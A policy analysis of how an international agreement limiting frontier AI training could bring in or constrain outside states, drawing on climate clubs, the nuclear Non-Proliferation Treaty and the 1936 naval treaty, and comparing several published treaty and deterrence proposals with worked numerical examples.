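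In principle, members could keep raising the cost of staying out until every country joined. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus studies how far this would work for climate change. A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. He estimates that countries acting alone would therefore make only about 12% of the effort that would be best for the world.

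Voluntary agreements hardly improve this. In a simple model with ten identical countries, the only stable outcome is for them to form five pairs, which together make a fifth of the ideal effort. Larger groups break up because each new member raises the effort expected of all the others, and the more they do, the more one of them can gain by leaving and enjoying the results for free.

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, other rich countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside, because it would avoid $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and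 gain $36.7 billion from its own.

He then divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. These are some of the results:

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| Any price tested | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | All 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, and the membership keeps changing |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, and the membership keeps changing |

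A small tariff can support a modest agreement, but even a 10% tariff, the highest tested, doesn't bring every region into a club with a carbon price of $100. Raising the price from $25 to $100 quadruples the cut in emissions. If costs rise with the square of the cut, as in the simple version of the model, members pay 16 times as much, while the tariff costs an outsider no more. Across all the combinations of carbon price and tariff, excluding those with no tariff, Canada joins 88% of the time, the United States 70%, China 63% and India 53%.

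These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he would change trade law to forbid it. China would be unlikely to obey such a rule if it thought the club's purpose was to keep it weak. Eichner and Pethig (2015) are less optimistic about trade threats. They find that a complete embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differ. In some cases the threat would hold an agreement together if outsiders believed it, but members would not want to carry it out. Payments between members can sometimes solve that problem.

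A club can also require less of some countries. In a model by Iverson (2024), the United States and the EU form a first tier, and other countries avoid tariffs if they charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. This achieves four and a half times as much as countries would acting separately, but only a third of the ideal. A licensing agreement could similarly require less of countries far behind the frontier, but not of China, because light regulation there would be American developers' main reason to object.

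### The nuclear treaty: outsiders under partial control

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to acquire one and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, which many of them feel the nuclear powers have not kept.

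The clause on non-members had a large gap. Members could sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-member if inspectors had access to the items sold, but the buyer didn't have to open its other facilities. The buyer could therefore run inspected reactors for electricity and make bombs at a separate, uninspected site.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a promise of peaceful use was not a reliable safeguard. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes before the treaty existed. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. In 1992, the group decided that a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must normally open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. India refused, and over the following years its nuclear power stations ran short of uranium.

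In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules so that its members could sell nuclear fuel and technology to India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and didn't have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme, and that India had a good record of not passing its technology to others. Critics replied that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get access to this trade, while India got it and kept its bombs. Pakistan asked for a similar exception and didn't get one, but China went on building reactors there.

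India had waited 34 years from its first nuclear test. By then, the United States wanted it as a partner against China, and foreign companies wanted to sell it reactors. China is a far more important customer for chips than India was for reactors, so a ban on sales to China would face commercial pressure much sooner. The American decision to allow sales of H200 chips to China is an early example of this pressure.

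Outsiders can also help one another. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani who had worked for a Dutch company that designed uranium centrifuges, used stolen designs in Pakistan's programme and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Three months is shorter than a five-month training run, so a country could leave an AI agreement with a similar clause and soon have a model that the agreement would have forbidden.

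Even so, nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

Software is easier to copy than nuclear material, which makes AI harder to contain. But AI may be easier to contain in another respect, because an old model loses much of its advantage when a better one appears, while an old bomb still deters an enemy. An outside state would therefore need a continuing supply of computing power. The number of failures the world can tolerate probably matters most. Nine nuclear powers have so far avoided nuclear war with one another, but if a single badly controlled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, limiting the number of outside states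 to four would not provide much protection.

### The naval treaty: what happened when Japan stayed out

The Second London Naval Treaty resembles a training licence more than its subject suggests. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* reproduces the rules, which required a member to tell the others a warship's size, speed and guns at least four months before laying its keel. If the design changed significantly before the keel was laid, the four months began again. The other members could not refuse permission, so the rule was closer to advance notice than to a licence, but they learned about each ship before construction began.

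The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The negotiators knew that Japan might stay out, so they included two exceptions. The first raised the gun limit to 16 inches if Japan or another party to the 1922 Washington treaty failed to accept 14 inches by April 1937. The second, Article 25, was known as the escalator clause and applied if a non-member authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits. A member could then announce how far it wanted to exceed them and why. The members would try to agree on the smallest possible increase, but after three months each could go ahead without an agreement.

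Japan objected to its rank under the Washington treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, Japanese admirals who opposed the ratio gradually prevailed over those who accepted it. By 1935, Japan was demanding equality, and its delegates walked out of the London conference in January 1936 when they didn't get it. Britain and the United States weren't greatly alarmed, because both believed they could outbuild Japan.

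A diplomatic record from the Office of the Historian describes British plans to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch gun limit and to avoid any action that would trigger the escalator clause. Japan didn't accept the limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. In November 1937, according to History Skills' *The Yamato battleship*, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which would displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. Japan kept both figures secret.

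In February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its shipbuilding plans. A chronology on ibiblio quotes their warning that they would have to believe "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized ships unless Japan gave assurances to the contrary. Japan refused to give details. On 8 March, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that any country outside the treaty had exceeded its limits. He still wanted to use the clause, because Japan's secrecy itself affected American security.

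The suspicion was correct, but the members had to act on it without proof. An AI agreement would often put governments in the same position, since satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. If members could use an escalator clause only after proving a violation, a secretive outsider could get far ahead. If suspicion were enough, a member that wanted to escape the limits could use a rumour as grounds.

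Hull didn't want any new upper limit, while Britain wanted a low one. On 30 June the three governments settled on 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records that the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament this was the lowest figure they could agree on. He added that Britain did not intend to build anything above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar agreement that day, and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows that Italy accepted the new limit in December.

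The escalator clause partly worked, because it kept the remaining members talking and gave them a higher limit when they might otherwise have had none. But it didn't restrain Japan, whose new ship was over 40% heavier than even that limit allowed. War broke out in Europe in 1939, and the treaty let any member at war suspend its obligations.

The timing would be much tighter with AI. The *Yamato* took four years to build, so three months of consultation made little difference to the balance of power. With an American lead of four to nine months, the same delay could use up a third to three-quarters of it. A larger battleship also didn't endanger the navy that owned it. If people fear losing control of AI, a clause that lets members train more dangerous models whenever an outsider does would add the members' risk to the outsider's, as in the earlier model where both countries eventually build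 the dangerous capability.

### When the thing a treaty limits brings power

The previous section's formula for when an offer of chips would persuade a country to join leaves out the power it might gain from training without limits. If P is the value it places on that power, it joins only if:

V(1 − s) > C + P

As before, V is the value of the hardware, s the share the country could replace and C the cost of the required laws. In the earlier example, where refusing cost a country $18 billion and joining cost $5 billion, the country would now refuse to join if it valued unrestricted training (P) at more than $13 billion. For ozone, P was close to zero, since no country became powerful by making CFCs.

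Nordhaus's example has the same weakness. In it, a 4% tariff makes the United States $44.1 billion a year better off inside the club than outside, or about 0.3% of its economic output in 2011. A government that believed AI would decide the balance of power would surely value AI at more than that. Members could raise the tariff, but Nordhaus stops at 10% because higher rates would begin to seriously burden trade and enforcement. The United States has taxed many Chinese goods at much higher rates for years without getting the changes it wanted.

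Refusing to sell chips would hurt an AI developer more directly than a general tariff, but it would also hurt the seller. In Nordhaus's model, countries gain from charging small tariffs, so they are willing to keep them. An export ban reduces sales for companies such as Nvidia and ASML, which gives their governments a reason to relax it, as CoCom members often wanted to do.

P also depends on what other countries do. If China wants powerful AI mainly because it fears American AI, reliable limits on American training would reduce that fear and make joining more attractive. If China mainly wants to lead, the same limits would give it an opportunity, and P would rise. Both motives probably exist in Beijing and in Washington. This makes verification useful for reassuring countries as well as for catching cheats, because limits make a country feel safer only if it believes they are being followed.

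How an agreement ranks its members would also affect whether they join. Japan eventually rejected a ratio that guaranteed it a smaller navy. By the 1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, governments treated fleets as measures of status as well as safety. China could see a licensing agreement that preserved an American lead in much the same way. Applying the same threshold to everyone would avoid an explicit ranking, though the country with more chips and better methods would still have an advantage below the threshold.

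### Which outsiders joined, and which didn't

China and India joined the ozone treaty when they could keep their trade, get help with the costs and switch to substitutes. Countries that had pursued nuclear weapons usually joined the nuclear treaty only after their security situation changed. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined in 1991, as the Cold War was ending and foreign troops were leaving Angola. Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's facilities. Argentina joined the global treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Their joint inspections are a more encouraging precedent for the United States and China than the ozone treaty, because they began with two competitors who each wanted to know what the other was doing. But Argentina and Brazil had not built a bomb, whereas the United States and China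 already have frontier models.

Suppliers temporarily contained a country outside a treaty when it needed something few countries could provide and those countries kept to a common policy. Restrictions on India limited its civilian nuclear programme but did not remove its weapons, and suppliers ended the restrictions when they came to value India's friendship more than the rule. Suppliers have similar leverage over China for now because it depends on foreign chipmaking machines.

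The naval limits failed because Japan could build everything it needed, hide what it was building and threaten the members' security if they kept to the old rules. An outside state with its own chip industry and secret data centres could undermine a licensing agreement in the same way. Members would then have to choose between letting it get ahead and loosening their own limits. When the naval treaty's members faced that choice in 1938, they took three months to agree on a higher limit, which was still far below what Japan was building.

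## How could an AI agreement bring outsiders in or limit what they can do?

An AI agreement can offer outside states benefits such as chips and customers if they join, and make frontier training harder for them if they refuse. Most countries would probably join, because few can make advanced chips themselves. A rival that wants frontier AI for military power is much less likely to join, and an agreement that requires its participation may never take effect.

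In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose that members trade AI products only with countries that an international body has certified. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) and Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would reward members with advanced chips and a share of what AI produces. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from Scholefield and colleagues, would require governments to pause a model that testers found too dangerous. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs and let members use force against a country that carried them out. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to restrain one another without an agreement, by threatening sabotage.

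| Design | Who must join first | What members gain | What outsiders lose | If the chief rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Enough large markets to make exclusion costly | Trade in AI with other certified countries | That trade | Members can start, but the world market splits |
| O'Keefe | The United States and its allies | A share of the benefits of safe AI | Advanced chips and cloud computing | Members start without it and restrict its chips |
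| Belfield | The main chip-supplying countries | Advanced chips; for close allies, a joint frontier project | Large quantities of the best chips | Members start without it and restrict its chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The United States and China | Assurance that others will pause dangerous models | Nothing specified | The treaty would not be effective |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Monitored use of AI chips | AI chips, most other modern chips and, in the last resort, safety from attack | The treaty can't start |
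| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Nobody | No membership | Any country that bids for dominance risks sabotage | The design assumes that rivals won't cooperate |

### Trading only with certified countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to regulate its developers to an international standard and restrict its own AI trade with uncertified countries. Members would refuse goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries inputs such as specialised chips. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the scheme includes a licence for training runs above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies could then turn away firms without a licence.

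Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails can't start new routes to the United States. A well-run airline can lose business because of its government's failings, which gives it a reason to lobby for better supervision. AI companies in an uncertified country would have the same reason to lobby their government.

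Scholefield and colleagues cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. This supports the scheme only in part, because a safety treaty that punishes countries by restricting trade is still about safety, and its members would lose business whenever they enforced it.

Outsiders' lost business would depend on which goods counted as AI products. If members banned only chatbots and similar services, a large outsider could manage without those sales. A ban on everything made with AI's help would soon cover most manufactured goods, and few governments would impose such a broad embargo on China. The scheme also concerns civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its armed forces trained models that the organisation never saw.

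### Chips and shared benefits as a reward

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that would use it peacefully. Members of the coalition he proposes would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting these efforts. Export controls on chips would serve the last commitment.

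Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would develop common safeguards from national rules and check that countries followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop selling large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by meeting the safeguards.

This design needs few countries to start, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain. It would also not affect ordinary trade, since the chips it covers make up less than 1% of high-end chips. Belfield expects suppliers to cooperate because none would want to equip a "compute haven" that undercut its own rules, but the history of CoCom suggests some would still want the sales.

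He thinks China would probably stay out of the agency at first, because of general hostility, anger over chip controls and American fears of espionage. He argues that his agreement would still be less hostile than current policy, since it would give China a way to get chips by accepting safeguards. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips, might resent the conditions too.

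Another of his proposals would make that offer less attractive. The United States and its allies would run a joint frontier project with private companies, and chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips to it first, or only to it. A country outside the project could then meet every safeguard and still have to wait for older chips. In Belfield's own judgement, the project would be better than a private or purely national one on five of seven qualities, including safety and peacefulness, but less feasible than either.

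Members would also need to be able to withdraw benefits from a country that broke the rules. They can cut off remote access to a model immediately, and chips lose much of their value as better ones appear. But if members hand over a model's weights, they can't retrieve the copies. Belfield's project would offer remote access and, with enough security, the weights.

Time is also a problem. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to set up, while the American lead over China is a matter of months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, his model for the AI agency, took about 13 years to settle its standard agreement on inspections.

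### What triggers the Conditional AI Safety Treaty?

The treaty from Scholefield and colleagues would impose duties in stages:

1. If a developer's training run is above a compute threshold, the model and its developer come under the treaty. Public AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and revise it.
2. The institutes test the model at intervals during development, and accredited auditors check the developer's security and management.
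3. If the institutes determine that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the government concerned must make the developer pause work on it.

Crossing the threshold would therefore trigger inspections rather than a halt, and a finding that a model is dangerous would halt only that model. The proposal would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would not exempt an international laboratory. A developer would need permission to start training only if a government added its own training licence.

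The wording doesn't require a pause when tests are inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to order a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. With current tests, the institutes often couldn't reach either conclusion. The UK's institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

A conditional duty is easier to accept than an immediate ban, because it requires little of countries until somebody finds a dangerous model. But by then the country that owns the model has much more to lose by stopping. That country's institute would probably know the model best, and would be under heavy pressure to call the risk acceptable. The provisions don't specify how institutes from different countries would settle a disagreement.

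They also set no penalty for outsiders. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining, so governments could combine their treaty with certification or an offer of chips.

### A ban led by the United States and China

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China joint control. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and could later admit others. Countries outside the council could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

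Under Article IV, any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Before the run, the government concerned would have to give the treaty's technical body access to all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the site, check that the developer was using only methods from an approved list, and give written permission, though either side could refuse. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause.

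The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Runs that need approval would cost from about $14,000 to $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so many university projects would need the consent of two governments, at least one of them foreign. The draft comes closer than any of the others to an international training licence, but it would license only models far behind the frontier.

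Article VI would greatly restrict outsiders' access to chips. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. An outsider could still rent AI chips in a member country, where inspectors would monitor them, though the authors suggest that members could end this too.

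If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII would then allow "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The country that acted would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It couldn't use the operation to take territory or change a government. A promise not to retaliate would bind other members but not the outsider.

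The same article applies to members, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, might have to rely on it against each other. The council can approve a surprise inspection or find a violation only if all its members agree, so either country could block a case against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries everything the technical body learns, and by letting any member act on credible evidence without asking the council first. But the final safeguard between the two countries would then be the threat of attack.

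Leaving would also be hard. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that believed its survival was at stake might refuse. The paper mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leaves them out of its draft agreement.

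Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, forgo some benefits of AI and create powers that governments could abuse. They prefer these drawbacks to a substantial risk of extinction. They also think a ban by the United States and China alone would not last, because the next most advanced developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Can the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

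Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the project was about to give the rival overwhelming power. It might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Each side knows this, which should deter both from seeking such power. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

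Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require countries to trust each other or sign anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear what would provoke them, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The MIRI draft doesn't require remote data centres, partly because Scher and colleagues think members could shut most data centres down without much harm to people nearby.

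The risk of escalation is a serious objection to sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas sabotage would mean striking first, in peacetime, at a country that might have nuclear weapons. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for their own Protective Actions are attacks on Iraq and Iran, including the Stuxnet computer worm and the air strikes of June 2025. Neither country had a nuclear weapon, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond. A cyberattack might provoke less anger than a bomb, but it might also delay the project by only a few weeks.

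A government could also attack by mistake. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments can't watch a rival's progress as reliably as this strategy requires. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't detect a new training method that makes the centre's chips several times as useful. Belfield notes that secrecy contributed to false alarms in the Cold War, such as American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap".

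Suppose a government's intelligence agencies were as accurate as the hypothetical licence reviewers described earlier, and one in ten foreign training runs were dangerous. If the government attacked every run its agencies flagged, more than two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

Supporters can reply that governments will be able to sabotage one another whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to discuss the rules in advance. They can also argue that a government unsure how its rival would react has good reason to be careful. But the threat of sabotage also gives a government reason to hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

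Belfield describes three choices for a country that expects to lose the race: accept the winner's dominance, negotiate, or threaten to use force. An alliance that shut China out completely would make negotiation less likely. He suggests the alliance could share edited risk assessments with its rivals to give them less reason to fear a surprise.

### Two countries license training and a third refuses

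Suppose two countries, Norland and Estia, require training licences and make most of the world's AI chips. A third, Veldia, refuses to join them. It owns 25,000 H100-equivalents and has ordered 75,000 more. With all 100,000, it could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about five months.

The figures in this example are invented. Each year, Veldia gains $10 billion from its AI sales to the two members and $8 billion from the AI chips it buys from them and can't replace. Complying with the members' rules would cost it $3 billion a year. As in the earlier formula, Veldia joins only if it would gain more from membership than it would lose by giving up unrestricted training.

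| Design | What Norland and Estia do | Veldia joins if it values unrestricted training at less than |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Stop buying its AI products and selling it AI chips | $15 billion a year |
| Chips and shared benefits | Stop selling it AI chips, but offer members AI services worth $4 billion a year | $9 billion a year |
| Conditional treaty | Nothing, unless they add a penalty | Veldia has no financial reason to join |
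| Ban on large runs | Stop selling it AI chips and other modern chips worth $50 billion a year | $55 billion a year |
| Threat of sabotage | Attack if a run looks dangerous enough | There is nothing to join |

The ban seems the most persuasive because it threatens much more trade, but it also demands more. Under certification, Veldia could apply for a licence for its planned run, whereas the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid even a run 500 times smaller. Veldia would therefore value staying out more if joining meant accepting the ban. Norland and Estia would also lose their sales of ordinary chips if they carried out the threat, so Veldia might doubt that they would.

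If Veldia refuses, the effect of the chip ban depends on whether the 75,000 chips on order have arrived. Without them, its run would take about 19 months instead of five. If training methods improved threefold a year, Veldia could cut that to about 17 months by waiting six months and then training an equally capable model in 11. The ban would therefore delay Veldia by about a year, but it would not delay this run at all if the chips had already arrived.

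Both suppliers also have to withhold their chips. If Estia delivered half of the order, Veldia would have 62,500 chips and could finish in less than eight months. Norland would have lost its sales and gained only a short delay.

Denying chips would not help enforce the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10^24 operations, which Veldia's existing 25,000 chips could reach in about 28 hours. Norland and Estia would have to persuade Veldia to stop, disable the chips themselves, or accept that Veldia would exceed the limit. This is the hardest problem for any design with a low threshold, because an outsider may already have all the hardware it needs.

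Under the conditional treaty alone, Norland and Estia would pause their own dangerous models but couldn't test Veldia's. Sabotage might interrupt Veldia's run for a while, but Veldia could attack their data centres in return. Licensing could make those data centres easier targets if Veldia learned from public records when and where each large run would start. A regulator might therefore have to keep some of those details secret, which would make its decisions harder for the public to judge.

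### When could members suspend their own limits?

If Veldia kept training, Norland and Estia would have to decide whether to keep their own rules. A suspension clause would let them relax certain limits when an outsider came too close, as the escalator clause did in the 1936 naval treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such clause. A member may act against an outsider that is pulling ahead, or give notice and leave, but it may not exceed the limits while it remains a member. This is consistent with Scher and colleagues' belief that superintelligence would be disastrous whoever built it. Someone who thinks that careful developers could build it safely, and that it matters who builds it first, would want a suspension clause.

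A clause that waited until the outsider had caught up would be useless, because members need time to respond. They should act when their lead falls to:

Lead = m + gt

Members of the agreement should act when their lead over an outsider falls to m + gt months, where m is the smallest lead they will accept, g is how many months the outsider gains on them each month, and t is how many months they need to notice the problem, agree on a response and train a new model. Suppose they want to stay two months ahead and Veldia, an outsider, gains half a month every month. If they need two months to notice, one to agree and five to train, they should act when their lead falls to six months. If agreement took three months, as it did in 1938, they would have to act at seven.

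With a lead of eight months, Norland and Estia could reach that point very soon after the agreement began. They could gain time by slowing Veldia down with chip controls, or by preparing a larger run in advance so that it needed only final permission. Preparing the run, however, might lead each member to suspect the other of planning to use the clause regardless of what Veldia did.

The clause should also limit what members may suspend. They could raise the compute threshold or shorten the regulator's deadline while keeping the rules on security, monitoring and incident reports. Otherwise members might respond to a reckless outsider by dropping their own safeguards. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A suspension clause could include the same time limit, so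 that a false alarm wouldn't permanently weaken the agreement.

Members would have to publish the evidence that could trigger the clause, such as a foreign model's test scores or the completion of a very large data centre. A clear trigger might discourage Veldia from racing, because Veldia would know that the members would respond. Veldia would also know how far it could go without provoking them.

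### Steps that need no treaty

Two countries with training licences could recognise each other's decisions. If Larkfield had to wait 60 days for each of two regulators in turn, the second wait would cost it another $288 million in idle chips. Recognition would avoid that cost, but companies might all apply to the more lenient regulator. The countries could instead share test results and inspection reports while letting each regulator make its own decision. They could also offer the same arrangement to an outsider that adopted similar rules, without waiting for it to sign a treaty.

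Governments have already begun to share testing. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Scholefield and colleagues explain that institutes would need to accept one another's results because each may get full access only to models developed in its own country. Regional institutes could help countries that can't afford their own.

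IFP wants the ten members of an existing international network, including Kenya, Japan, the European Union and the United States, to develop common guidelines and ways of checking compliance. It suggests they also work with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's. American and Chinese developers both use large numbers of chips in other countries, so an agreement between only their two governments would not cover some important sites.

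IFP recommends two topics for the Trump administration's September 2026 dialogue with China on AI risks. One is guidelines for managing the risks of AI that automates AI research, which have a modest precedent in the safety commitments that companies from both countries signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The other is verification, including which technologies each side would accept and whether the two countries or a third party should do the checking. IFP points out that without verification, each side would be tempted to claim it was managing the risks while continuing to race.

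The guidelines could include thresholds agreed in advance. For example, IFP suggests that one threshold could be an AI system finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption. If a system crossed a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or customer services. This would be less demanding than a licence, because companies could carry on until then, but it would still give both governments practice in deciding what counts as dangerous.

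Scher and colleagues also describe smaller steps that might lead to their treaty. The United States and China could promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. They could set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs. Neither would need the other's permission to train, but each could check the notices against evidence from its satellites and spies to learn how honest its rival was before agreeing to any limits.
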